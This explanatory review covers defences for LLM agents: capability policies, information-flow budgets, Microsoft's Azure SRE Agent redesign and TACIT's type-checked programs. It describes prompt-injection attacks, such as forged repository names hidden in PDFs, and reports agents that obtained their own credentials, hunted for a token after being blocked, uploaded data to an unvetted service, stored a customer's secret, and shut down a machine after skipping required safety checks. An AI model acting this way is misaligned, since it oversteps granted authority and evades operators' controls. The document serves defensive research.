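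AGENTCAP prevented most of the harm, but the final drop from 5.09 or 8.63 percent with GPT-4o to zero with GPT-5.4 must come from what the newer model did or didn't attempt. Both models ran under the same policies, which left the same gaps. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only at changing what the agent wrote, which a check on tool calls can't catch. Others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or brought in a forged value through a field that nobody had labelled untrusted. Each figure comes from a single run, and none of the attackers adapted their methods to AGENTCAP.

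### Hidden tools and leases written by a model

AGENTCAP lets the model propose any call and then checks it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) instead describes a method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, that hides dangerous tools from the model until it needs them. The method works out which tools lead from the current state of the task to the goal, and offers a risky one only after a trusted step has authorised it. For example, an assistant replying to an email gets `send_email` only after the system has confirmed the recipient, and an assistant summarising an email never gets it.

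The benchmark contains 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looks useful too early. Seven models attempted each task under three versions of an attack. The attacked models called the dangerous tool in 25 percent of trials when a filter considered only usefulness, and in none with the authorisation check. The 25 percent reflects the benchmark's design, since 20 of the 80 tasks contained a shortcut through a dangerous tool. When injected text could forge the authorisation, the rate returned to 25 percent.

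The method doesn't check arguments, so once `send_email` is available, an injection can still change the address. AGENTCAP's check on protected arguments could catch that change. When a tool is missing, though, an attacker has nothing to probe.

Both systems rely on rules that someone wrote in advance. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system in which a language model drafts the permissions for each task as a short-lived lease. An ordinary program with fixed rules accepts or rejects the lease after checking where each part came from. Only the user can supply a destination or an approval. Tool descriptions supply the form of the call, workflow instructions supply the procedure, and documents and tool results supply only data.

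Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and file an issue, a note for developers, in the code repository `org/proj`. One of the PDFs contains hidden instructions to use `attacker/repo` instead. The model may well write that name into the lease, but the checker rejects it because it doesn't appear in the user's request. The same check catches accidental errors, such as mistaking a table heading for the repository name. A manipulated model can make the lease too narrow, but it can't give itself more access than the user authorised.

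Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks through the checker, which accepted none of the unsafe ones. When they treated all four sources as equally trusted, it accepted 94 percent of the events it should have refused. They have not yet measured attack success with a live agent, so these figures describe only the checker, not the whole system.

### When permitted tools combine into a forbidden effect

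Even a perfect check on each call can miss harm that arises from several calls together. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a spreadsheet of salaries, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises the two and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent is allowed to make each call, but together the four calls send confidential salaries to people who shouldn't have them. Jiang and colleagues call this permission laundering, which can happen without an attacker.

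A simple remedy is to forbid dangerous combinations of tools. AGENTCAP can stop an agent from having permission to both read sensitive data and contact outsiders at the same time. However, a flat ban like this also stops an agent that reads the salaries and then emails someone about lunch. *Unsafe Only in Combination* (2026) describes a more selective system, which looks for harmful combinations of abilities, such as reading untrusted messages, querying a private database and sending data out. It then repairs the offending call with the smallest change, and it reduced attack success from 27.03 to 1.18 percent across three benchmarks.

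ChainCaps follows the data instead. Every value carries a budget, which is the set of places it may still go. The earlier systems attenuate what a program may do, and this one attenuates what may happen to a piece of information. Suppose the salary spreadsheet may only appear on the user's screen, while the industry figures may appear on screen or leave by email. The example then runs as follows:

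1. The agent reads the spreadsheet, whose budget is {screen}.
2. It fetches the industry figures, whose budget is {screen, email}.
3. It summarises both. The summary's budget contains only what the two have in common, {screen}.
4. It tries to email the summary. Email isn't in the budget, so ChainCaps blocks the call. The agent can still show the summary to the user.

In general, if a tool t combines the values x₁ to xₖ into a result y, then

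B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where B is a value's budget and Pass(t) is the most that the tool lets its results do. An intersection never contains anything that was missing from one of its parts. However many tools the agent chains together, the result can't go anywhere that one of its sources was forbidden to go. Rewording or translating the salaries doesn't help either, because the budget depends on where the text came from and not on what it says.

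A simple label such as "secret" would be less exact, since one document may be safe to show on screen but not to email, and another may be safe to send to one website but not to others. With m possible destinations there are 2ᵐ sets of permissions, so ten destinations would require 1,024 labels. A budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries.

Everything the model has read may influence what it writes next, and no outside program can tell which words influenced which. ChainCaps therefore applies the salaries' restriction to everything the model writes after reading them, including the email about lunch. This caused false alarms on 45 percent of difficult but harmless tasks. Clearing the restriction at the start of each new task reduced that to 20 percent. A single-use signed token can also release a particular result to a particular destination.

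Jiang and colleagues ran 56 harmful and 26 harmless tasks on five models, three times each. Without ChainCaps, between 25.2 and 67.8 percent of the harmful tasks succeeded. With it, between 0 and 4.8 percent did, and the agents still completed 96 to 100 percent of the harmless tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, the success rate of harmful tasks fell from 31.5 to 3.6 percent. The tasks concentrate on this kind of failure, so the rates without ChainCaps don't describe ordinary office work.

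Most of the remaining failures involved a shell or a script. ChainCaps monitors calls between the agent and its tool servers, but it can't follow data through a chain of shell commands or a program that the agent writes and later runs. ChainCaps treats a secret like any other value, so an operator at PocketOS could in principle have given the token a budget that covered only domain changes. But the agent sent its request with `curl` from a shell, so ChainCaps might never have connected the token with the deletion.

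### Who writes the scopes, and what they fail to foresee

The checks themselves cost almost nothing. Each step that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao timed took less than 0.2 milliseconds, and ChainCaps typically adds 0.13 milliseconds to a call. The expense is in the rules. Someone has to state what each tool does, which data are confidential and where they may go. Jiang and colleagues compared descriptions of varying quality:

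| Who wrote the descriptions | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| Authors following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive authors | 27.3% | 50% |

The naive descriptions let most attacks through and stopped half the legitimate work. The checklist's good result is encouraging, because most companies will not have an expert in this. But even careful authors make mistakes. In a customer-service policy, AGENTCAP's analysis program found that no agent could ever delete a customer record, because one rule required a permission that another excluded.

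Benchmarks probably understate how much these policies reduce an agent's usefulness. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their AgentDojo policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's list of user tasks, so they knew every legitimate request in advance. Real users ask for things no policy author has seen. Having a model write the policy for each task doesn't remove the problem. Progent, an earlier system that does this, let through about as many attacks as AGENTCAP with GPT-4o, but completed only 59.64 percent of tasks under attack, compared with AGENTCAP's 74.88 percent. Its policies often allowed only the values the model had anticipated, so they blocked legitimate calls that used others.

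Some ordinary requests are hard to handle in any system that requires destinations to come from the user. If someone writes "pay the attached invoice", the account number is in the invoice, which is where an attacker would put a false one. The policy can allow the payment despite that risk, or it can require the user to confirm the account.

The systems differ in how they handle a task that needs something new. AGENTCAP returns the reason for a refusal so the agent can look for a permitted alternative. Causal gating pauses for a person's approval if no trusted step can supply it. PORTICO can extend access during a task. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, this allowed work that a fixed narrow scope had blocked, but only where the contract had provided for the extension. The model cannot expand its own authority in any of these systems. A person therefore has to handle the exceptions, and someone who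 tires of them may issue a credential that covers everything.

An agent may also respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it. The PocketOS agent began searching for a token after a credential mismatch stopped its work in staging.

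## Microsoft's operations agent: moving limits out of the agent's reach

Microsoft had a similar problem with its own operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, which obtained a new credential when its old one expired. The company responded by rebuilding the system that surrounds the agent. Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in systems that run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and can repair them, for example by restarting a service. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such systems running. The agent uses models from Anthropic or OpenAI, according to *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* (msandbu, 2026).

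Two Microsoft engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describe the agent's first year in production in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). They assume the agent will eventually do anything its environment permits, even without an attacker, so they put the limits where the agent can't inspect or change them.

### Four failures in ordinary work

None of the failures that led to the redesign involved an attacker. During an early test, the agent's short-lived credential for GitHub, a code-hosting site, expired. Only the harness, the program that runs the model and controls its tools, was supposed to supply a new one, but the agent obtained one itself and saved it for later use.

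On another occasion, an alert included a screenshot, but the agent had no tool for reading images. It found a free, unvetted text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the screenshot and read the text that came back. This was a test image, but the agent could have sent a customer's screenshot there.

The agent also found a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to its long-term memory, with a note never to use it. This left copies of the credential in two places where nobody would think to look when replacing it.

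The agent had instructions to run five safety checks before deallocating virtual machines, which means stopping them and releasing their hardware. In the most serious failure, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent recalled an earlier case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown.

| What the agent did | What Microsoft changed | Can it still happen? |
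|---|---|---|
| Obtained its own credential | Moved the harness and the real credentials off the agent's machine | No, for credentials that the platform issues |
| Uploaded an image to an unknown service | Blocked all destinations that nobody has approved | No, where that setting is on |
| Stored a customer's secret | Began an internal trial of a filter on tool results | Yes |
| Shut down a machine with checks missing | Required a person to approve changes | Yes, if the person approves or the command avoids the approval step |

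Mehta and Agarwal give the operator's own account, and they don't report how many tasks the agent attempted or how often it went wrong before and after the redesign. Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it ran more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and that they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. In April it described the same number of incidents as "handled autonomously" but, as FORSMILE's *Microsoftの運用AI「Azure SRE Agent」* (2026) points out, didn't define the term. Microsoft also reported that one service, Azure App Service, now contained incidents in three minutes, compared with an average of 40.5 hours for people alone. It didn't show that the incidents were comparable, and neither the incident count nor the three-minute figure covers cases in which the agent made things worse.

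### A separate machine and a closed network

In the original design, the harness, the credentials and the code the model wrote shared one machine. Microsoft took this layout from coding assistants, which usually have a person watching. A check that runs on the same machine is weak because the agent's code can alter or stop the program meant to inspect it.

The harness now runs separately from the agent, and each agent gets its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. Microsoft rejected containers, a lighter form of isolation, because they share the host's kernel. The agent can still inspect files, start programs and install software inside the microVM. It can reach the harness only through a narrow set of calls, so it can't read or modify the code that supplies its tools and credentials.

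All outbound traffic goes through a proxy on the far side of that boundary, and the proxy blocks requests to unapproved destinations. The agent can still try to upload a screenshot to an unknown service, but the proxy stops the request, so this setting makes uploads to unapproved services inexpressible.

Customers haven't always had that protection by default. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* describes a default mode that lets the agent reach any address on the internet. Customers can instead choose an allow list or send the agent's traffic through their own private network and firewall. The private-network option became generally available four days after Mehta and Agarwal's account, according to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026).

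The stricter modes can interrupt the agent's access to code repositories and software packages. These come from public services whose addresses change often, so a firewall that filters by IP address can block GitHub when its list is out of date. Microsoft provides switches that let this traffic bypass the customer's network, and describes them as a temporary measure.

When a firewall blocks a request, the agent reports the error and continues with the data it can still reach. Data was also missing before the mistaken shutdown, so a network rule that prevents leaks could make a wrong repair more likely.

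A closed network doesn't stop data from leaving through an approved service. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, the standard approval step covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails and post to Teams, Microsoft's chat program, without approval unless the customer adds a rule.

### Credentials the agent can use but never hold

The agent's tools still have to log in to GitHub and Azure. If the real credentials were inside the microVM, any program there could steal them. Blocking unknown destinations wouldn't help much, because a thief would use a stolen GitHub credential at GitHub, which the agent has to be able to reach.

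Microsoft therefore gives the tools a handle in place of the credential. Suppose the agent has repaired a configuration file and runs `git push` to send the change to one branch of a repository. Git asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a handle, which it attaches to its request. The proxy checks four restrictions before it lets the request through:

1. **One call.** The handle works only for the `git push` that asked for it, and not for anything else in the session.
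2. **One destination.** It works only for that repository. The agent can't use it to copy the code to another repository or a public page.
3. **One operation.** It allows a push to that branch, but not a change to the repository's settings.
4. **One use.** Once the request is complete, sending the handle again achieves nothing.

If the request passes, the proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request. The real credential never enters the microVM or the text that the model reads. Renewal also happens outside the microVM, so the agent no longer has a chance to replace an expired credential. The handle works only at the proxy, so an attacker gains nothing by having the agent paste it into an email.

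Each restriction stops a misuse that the others would allow. For example, a single-use handle with no fixed destination would still let a hijacked agent push the code once to an attacker's repository. But no handle can stop the agent from picking the wrong repository among those it is allowed to write to.

The design also covers only credentials that the platform issues. PocketOS's agent found its token in an ordinary file, and a Microsoft customer could just as easily leave one in a repository. Mehta and Agarwal don't say whether the proxy would reject a request with such a token.

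Microsoft tells customers that this arrangement makes credential theft "structurally impossible". That claim is too strong, because the protection depends on the proxy and the service that issues the credentials. Other software outside the agent's machine has already had security flaws. MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records one in the agent's gateway. Premiere PC's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege vulnerabilities* lists another, in which a missing authorisation check let a legitimate user gain extra privileges. Neither notice reports stolen credentials. A better-behaved model would not have prevented either flaw.

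### Secrets that arrive as data

Handles don't protect a secret that appears in the output of a legitimate command. A log, a configuration file or a customer's repository may contain a password as ordinary text. Once the model has read the password, the agent can copy it into its notes, its memory or a request to another agent. The note not to use the customer's credential was sensible, but the agent had already spread the credential by then.

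Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model sees them. The filter can remove only the secrets it detects, and a password in the middle of a sentence may look like any other word. Storing a customer's secret is therefore still a residual action.

The product also blocks every command that accesses Key Vault, Azure's store for secrets, according to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*. This block wouldn't have helped here, because the credential was in a code repository. Microsoft's *Security Overview* adds that the conversation history may include excerpts from tool results and remains until someone deletes it. Memory files also persist from one session to the next.

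### Reads run, changes wait, deletions fail

Mehta and Agarwal describe a current production rule under which the agent can read without asking, a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. They consider this safe but too blunt, because restarting a test machine needs the same approval as shutting down a critical one. If a person has to approve every useful step, that person is still running the system "one click at a time".

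Apart from the blocked commands, the agent can run anything in Azure's command-line program that its identity has permission for. One documented example is `az role assignment create`, which gives someone new access rights. An agent with that command and enough authority could change permissions, possibly including its own, so its designers would again have to ask whether a right could leak.

Commands are also hard to sort by name. According to a post collected in Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, the agent has to use the tool for write commands to read a customer's spending data, because Azure's billing service expects that kind of request. An operator who wants unattended cost reports may therefore have to exempt some "write" commands from approval. An ordinary update can also destroy a working configuration without using the word "delete".

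Customers can also let the agent act without waiting for approval. The product has a Review mode, which asks before changing Azure resources, and an Autonomous mode, which acts at once. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but *Run modes* lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, the system automatically approves requests in Autonomous mode, even under an explicit rule to ask first. The rule that every change needs approval therefore may not hold for a given customer's agent.

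### Permission to act and the right moment to act

The agent had permission to deallocate the machine, so the mistaken shutdown didn't require a stolen credential or a forbidden connection. Even a handle with all four restrictions would have been valid for that call, machine and operation. The agent's mistake was deallocating the machine before the safety checks were complete.

Mehta and Agarwal argue that the decision in such a case depends on what the operation does, what it affects and how good the evidence is, so it can't be made from the command alone. Restarting a disposable test machine that has clearly stopped responding carries little risk, but restarting a machine is dangerous if other services depend on it or if the only sign of trouble is a check that never ran.

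Mehta and Agarwal are therefore building a guard outside the agent's reasoning that scores each proposed action on all three. Low-risk actions with current evidence would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person. They call the guard the least settled part of their design and give no test results. Anthropic's Claude Code and Meta's agent guardrails also classify actions before they run.

A fixed rule could have prevented this shutdown. A program outside the model could record the five checks and issue a handle for deallocation only if all five had recently passed, much as AGENTCAP makes some permissions depend on others. Shutting down a machine with a check missing would then be inexpressible. The agent could still wrongly shut down a machine that passed all five checks but mattered for a reason not on the list. Catching that error takes judgment by the agent, the guard or a person.

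Both the rule and the guard need a way to distinguish missing evidence from evidence that nothing is wrong. An empty error log may mean that there were no errors, or that the logs have stopped arriving. Microsoft's *Preparing Your IIS VM for Azure SRE Agent* (2026), a guide to monitoring web servers, reports that diagnosis depended less on the model than on the evidence it could see. The guide recommends an alert for any machine that hasn't reported in the last ten minutes, but warns that the alert misses machines that have never reported. The web server's request logs arrive in batches about every five minutes, so someone has to decide how old evidence can be and still count as current.

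Human reviewers face the same difficulty. *Execute Mitigations* shows a sample request to restart a service that is running out of memory. The evidence includes current memory readings and a note that a restart fixed a similar problem in the past. A busy engineer could easily give too much weight to the note, which is the kind of evidence that misled the agent when it shut down the virtual machine.

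### Limiting the agent to the caller's authority

An operations agent usually serves a whole team, so a junior employee could ask it to do something that only an administrator may do. This is the confused deputy problem again. Microsoft's fourth layer uses the caller's role to determine which tools, data, memory and credentials each session can reach. Readers can only watch the agent, users can chat with it, operators can manage its shared settings, and administrators can approve powerful actions. As with delegated grants, a session may have less authority than the caller but never more.

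The rule must also cover memory. Otherwise, a user with few rights could teach the agent a habit that it later follows in an administrator's session.

The closest match to this rule is a read-only version of the agent that Microsoft introduced for its Azure Container Apps service in November 2026. It works under the identity of the person asking, so it can access only what that person can access.

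Other parts of the product don't fit the rule as well. Microsoft's *Managed connectors in Azure SRE Agent (preview)* describes connections to outside services such as Jira and Slack. An administrator can fix the recipient of an email as `oncall@contoso.com` and let the agent write only the subject and body. The server fills in the address, so the agent can't send mail through that tool to anyone else. But the connection uses the credentials of the person who set it up, whoever is chatting with the agent, so a colleague without access to a Jira project might still be able to read it by asking the agent.

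Administrators can also lend the agent their own authority when its identity lacks a permission. According to *Security Overview*, the loan lasts for the rest of the task, rather than the single call that a handle allows. Sub-agents share the main agent's identity, as msandbu notes, so delegating work to one doesn't by itself reduce the authority involved.

Separate agents with separate identities avoid this problem. In a scenario from Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* (2026), an agent for a shop's checkout service traces a fault to a network gateway it cannot access. It asks the networking team's agent to investigate, and that agent finds a faulty configuration change. An engineer on the networking team approves the repair, and the checkout agent never gains authority over the gateway.

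### Routes around the controls

Mehta and Agarwal admit that they keep finding gaps. One of two that Microsoft recently closed let the agent carry out a blocked action through a different tool that skipped the check. The mistaken shutdown had also gone through a route that the approval policy didn't cover. The agent has a shell, Python and a cloud command line, and a rule on one doesn't restrict the others. *Tool Access Policies*, for example, explains that a pattern written for shell commands doesn't match Python code, which needs its own rule. A check at the proxy is harder to avoid because every outbound request has to pass through the proxy, whichever tool sent it.

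The other gap was that an outside tool server using the Model Context Protocol could change what its tools did after an administrator had approved it, and the protocol had no way to detect this. If `get_report` later gained the ability to edit reports, a rule that allowed the tool by name would still let it run.

Some exceptions are deliberate. Customers can write hooks, which are checks that run before or after a tool call, and an administrator's hook can override even a global ban. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, hooks set for the main agent control whether it may start a sub-agent, but the sub-agent doesn't inherit them. Anyone relying on a hook to stop a dangerous command has to set it for the sub-agent too.

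### Whether better models reduce the damage

Mehta and Agarwal argue that better models will make mistakes rarer but won't reduce the damage when one happens. This is true of any particular mistake. A command to shut down the wrong machine does the same harm whichever model wrote it. If an agent takes n unattended actions, each has a probability p of being a harmful mistake, and such a mistake does damage d on average, the expected damage is

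n × p × d.

A better model lowers p. Microsoft's layers mainly limit d by restricting what each action can reach, but they also lower p when they make a particular mistake inexpressible.

But a better model can also reduce d. It may try a restart before a shutdown, or undo a mistake before customers are affected. Greater ability can also add risk, since a weaker model might not have managed to replace its own GitHub credential. A model that is better at getting past obstacles is more likely to find a route the designers overlooked, unless its judgment about when to stop improves too.

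Microsoft expects to let smarter models do more without review, so the number of unattended actions will probably rise too. Suppose a new model makes harmful mistakes in one action in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, and the operator then allows 10,000 unattended actions a week instead of 1,000. The expected number of harmful mistakes is still one a week. The extra work may be worth it, but the system is no safer unless each mistake also does less damage.

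Mehta and Agarwal are right that an operator shouldn't drop the outer limits just because the model has improved. But their evidence doesn't show how much those limits have helped. To show that, Microsoft would need to publish the rate of harmful actions before and after each change, along with any model changes in the same period.

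## Agents that write type-checked programs: the TACIT experiment

Microsoft's operations agent could get around a rule on one tool by using another. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a system called TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). The agent can act only by writing a short program in Scala, a general-purpose language that Odersky created, and a compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs.

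An action written this way is a typed action, which means a type checker rejects forbidden uses before anything runs. The agent keeps much of a shell's flexibility because it can write loops, combine tools and process their results.

TACIT is a tool server that existing agents such as Claude Code can connect to. The operator has to switch off the agent's own shell, file and web tools, as the project's code page, lampepfl's *TACIT*, recommends. Otherwise the agent can use them to bypass the compiler.

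### How a type records what code can touch

A type describes what kind of value something is. In Scala, 42 has the type `Int`, a whole number, and "hello" has the type `String`, a piece of text. A function that counts the letters in a text has the type `String -> Int`, because it takes text and produces a number. The compiler checks that the types fit together before the program runs, and rejects any program that passes a number to a function that takes text.

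If the compiler rejects a program, none of it runs. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives the example of a model that has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance. The model's code subtracts the 50 but then returns a sentence instead of a number. The compiler rejects the program, so the balance is still 100. In a language that checks types only at run time, the balance would have changed before the error occurred.

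In most languages, a function's type doesn't record its side effects, so a function that tidies a text has the same type as one that also emails the text to a stranger. Scala's experimental capture checking adds a capture set to a type, which lists the capabilities (in Hardy's sense) that the code may use, such as an open file. A function that takes text and writes it to file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. A function with an empty capture set is called pure.

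The compiler works out the capture set from the code, so a model can't hide a capability by leaving it out of the type. Where a program permits the capabilities in a set D, the compiler accepts a function with capture set C only if

C ⊆ D.

If D is empty, the compiler accepts only pure functions. The capture set includes everything the code might use, even in a branch that never runs, so the compiler also rejects some harmless programs.

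### Secret text that code can change but not reveal

Suppose a coding agent uses a cloud-hosted model and works in a folder that contains a secret key. TACIT gives the agent's program the key inside a wrapper of type `Classified[String]`. The program can't take the text out. It can only hand the wrapper's `map` function some code to apply to the text, and `map` accepts only pure functions:

```
val key = readClassified("secrets/key.txt")
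key.map(s => s.trim)      // accepted, and the result stays wrapped
key.map(s => println(s))  // rejected, because printing needs a capability
```

In the last line, D is empty and C contains the capability for printing. Code that writes the key to another file fails for the same reason. Opening a new file inside `map` fails too, because even requesting file access requires a capability.

If the program prints the wrapper, the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. The user can read the real text on a separate channel. A secret read in one turn stays wrapped in later turns of the conversation.

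Pure code can trim a text or count its words, but it can't summarise a contract. For that, TACIT has a function that sends wrapped text to a second model, which runs locally without tools, and then wraps that model's answer. The planning model never reads the contract, so instructions hidden there can't redirect its actions, though they could still distort the summary the user reads.

ChainCaps had to restrict everything a model wrote after reading a secret. TACIT avoids this by keeping the secret out of the main model's input. It also checks information flow before the program runs, whereas *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents, attaches labels to values and updates those labels during execution.

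### File access that ends with its block

A program asks for file access with `requestFileSystem`, followed by a directory and a block of code. Inside the block, the program has a capability, `fs`, for the files in that directory. It might try to keep this access by returning a function that reads a file later:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/data"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("plans.txt").read()
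```

The returned function has the type `() ->{fs} String`. But `fs` exists only inside the block, so the type of a value outside the block can't include it, and the compiler rejects the program. PORTICO withdraws file handles while the agent is running, and TACIT gets a similar result before the program starts.

Agents make this mistake without bad intent. In one test run that Odersky and colleagues reproduce, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from the block, and the compiler rejected the code because each handle's type included the capability it came from. Ordinary text can leave the block, however, so the agent can still use text it has read after the block closes.

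The compiler can't check whether a path lies inside `/data`, because the path may depend on text that doesn't exist until the program runs. The library checks it then. The agent also chooses which directory to request, so the operator has to set an outer limit. According to Glama's *TACIT*, a later copy of the project's documentation, the default limit for files is the server's working directory. Network access has no default limit, so the agent can name any site in its request unless the operator lists the permitted ones.

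### Three properties and a list of things to trust

The guarantee requires three properties of the agent's language:

- Capability safety means that code can't forge a capability or drop one from a type. Many languages allow a cast, which tells the compiler to treat a value as if it had another type. With an unchecked cast, an agent could relabel a function that writes files as pure.
- Capability completeness means that every effect that matters for safety requires a capability, apart from effects that the system contains at run time. If an agent could call Java's ordinary file functions from Scala, it wouldn't need `fs`.
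- Local purity means that the language can require one piece of code to use no capabilities, or only certain ones, while the rest of the program can still act. The wrapper's `map` function depends on this.

Full Scala allows unchecked casts and unrestricted library calls. TACIT therefore uses safe mode, a subset of the language that excludes them. Code in safe mode can call a library only if the library is also written in safe mode or its programmer has marked it `@assumeSafe`. In the second case, the programmer has to verify that the library is safe, according to Scala's *Safe Mode*.

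A program could leak a secret by putting it in an error message. Safe mode still allows errors, because almost any operation can fail and tracking every failure in the types would be too cumbersome. Instead, TACIT catches errors at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any other secret.

Odersky and colleagues list these trusted components:

- the Scala compiler, with capture checking and safe mode
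- the TACIT library, through which programs reach files, commands and the network
- the runtime that executes accepted programs
- the local model, if the operator lets it process secrets

They don't trust the cloud model, and assume that it may cooperate fully with an attacker.

Researchers have proved some of the compiler's rules sound, meaning that a program that passes the check can't do what its types exclude. Odersky and colleagues cite machine-checked proofs for the basic rules, including those in *What's in the Box* (2025), but add that safe mode still needs its own argument. Later work provides part of it. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for an extension of capture checking. *System Capybara* (2026) proves memory safety and related properties for a core language, but not for the fuller language programmers would use. All of these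 proofs concern mathematical models of Scala, so a bug in the compiler could still let a forbidden program through.

In March 2026, according to lampepfl, the prototype enforced the safe subset by searching the agent's code for forbidden patterns. This is a weaker check because it works only if someone has thought of every pattern. Scala 3.8.3 then included safe mode as an experimental feature, as Mazur announced in *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!*. Glama's copy of the documentation lists safe mode as on by default in one place and as optional in another, so it is safer for an operator to set it explicitly.

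### 131 attempts to extract a secret

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues gave an agent a software project with a folder of keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 injection attacks, for 120 trials. The attacks ranged from notes in code comments to fake system errors that asked for credentials. In another 11 trials, the user's own request was malicious. The user asked for secrets outright in five of these and used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency, in the other six.

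Two models each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text. The table shows the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped, all 131 trials | 100% | 100% |
| Plain text, 120 injection trials | 100% | 97.5% |
| Plain text, 11 malicious requests | 81.8% | 27.3% |
| Plain text, all 131 trials | 98.5% | 91.6% |

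Sonnet resisted every injection without help from the types. Its two failures came from malicious requests with a pretext. MiniMax followed three injections and complied with eight of the 11 malicious requests. The totals depend heavily on the mix of trials. If half the trials had been malicious requests and the failure rate for each type had stayed the same, Sonnet would have resisted about 91 percent of all trials and MiniMax about 62 percent.

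The test supports a narrower claim about trained judgment than the totals suggest. Sonnet's judgment did as well as the compiler against these ten injections, but it did worse when the request came from the user. In that case a model has to guess whether an administrator's story is true, whereas the compiler applies the same rule to everyone.

The wrapper protects secrets from the cloud model and its provider, but not from anyone who can read the user's private channel. An impostor at the user's terminal could ask the agent to print a key and read it there. The test counted only the agent's own output.

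The 131 trials also cannot establish a guarantee. If they were independent, seeing no leaks would rule out only true leak rates above about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Sonnet's clean record on 120 injections allows a rate of up to about 2.5 percent. The wrapper can be expected to do better because the argument from the type rules also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

Wrapping the secrets didn't make the agents less useful in this test. Sonnet completed 99.2 percent of the legitimate tasks with wrapped secrets and 83.3 percent with plain text. MiniMax completed 90.0 percent with wrapped secrets and 88.3 percent with plain text. Sonnet often ran out of time or turns in the plain-text trials. When it noticed an injection, it sometimes stopped to warn the user instead of finishing the task. Odersky and colleagues think their setup may explain some of the difference, so Sonnet's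 16-point gap should not be attributed entirely to its caution.

### Whether agents can still do their work

Few people have written Scala with capture checking, so models have seen little of it in training. To find out whether models could use it, Odersky and colleagues compared typed programs with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Three models did slightly better with Scala in both settings. The gains ranged from 0.8 points, for DeepSeek V3.2 on airline tasks, to 3.7 points, for gpt-oss-120b on shop tasks. The team attributes the gains to the clearer structure of the results and the compiler's error messages.

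On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, MiniMax fixed 41.7 percent with Scala and 43.3 percent with its usual tools, a difference of five faults. On τ²-bench, between 0.32 and 7.93 percent of programs needed a retry, and those usually compiled after one or two more attempts. Many errors were mundane, such as a dollar sign that Scala read as the start of a variable name.

These results show that models can write the language. They are weaker evidence about the drawbacks of hiding data from the model, because the published functions for the airline and the shop return ordinary values that it can read.

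Zhao and colleagues had less success with LACUNA, in which the model's code also controls the agent's loop of planning and acting. On a larger version of τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0 percent of tasks with LACUNA and 90.0 percent with ordinary tool calls. The paper calls this "on par", but a 14-point gap seems too large for that description. The compiler rejected 22.4 percent of DeepSeek's programs on shop tasks, and 89 percent of the programs that a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote for telecom tasks. The setups differ too much for a direct comparison with TACIT, but the results show that how much typed code hinders an agent depends on how well the model writes it.

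The clearest evidence on hidden data comes from AgentDojo. Odersky and colleagues also moved its four settings to TACIT, and in this version most functions that read emails, messages, files and web pages return wrapped text. The table compares the share of tasks completed with TACIT and with CaMeL, an earlier system that also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model.

| Setting | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT |
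|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 52.8% | 56.9% |
| Workspace | 81.4% | 52.9% | 53.8% | 50.5% |
| Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 1.4% | 64.3% |

Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems as comparably useful, which is fair for banking. But with o4-mini-high, TACIT's completion rate was 28.5 percentage points lower on workspace tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. Many of those tasks involve reading messages and acting on them, and the agent has to write its code without seeing the messages. That may explain part of the gap, although CaMeL faces a similar problem.

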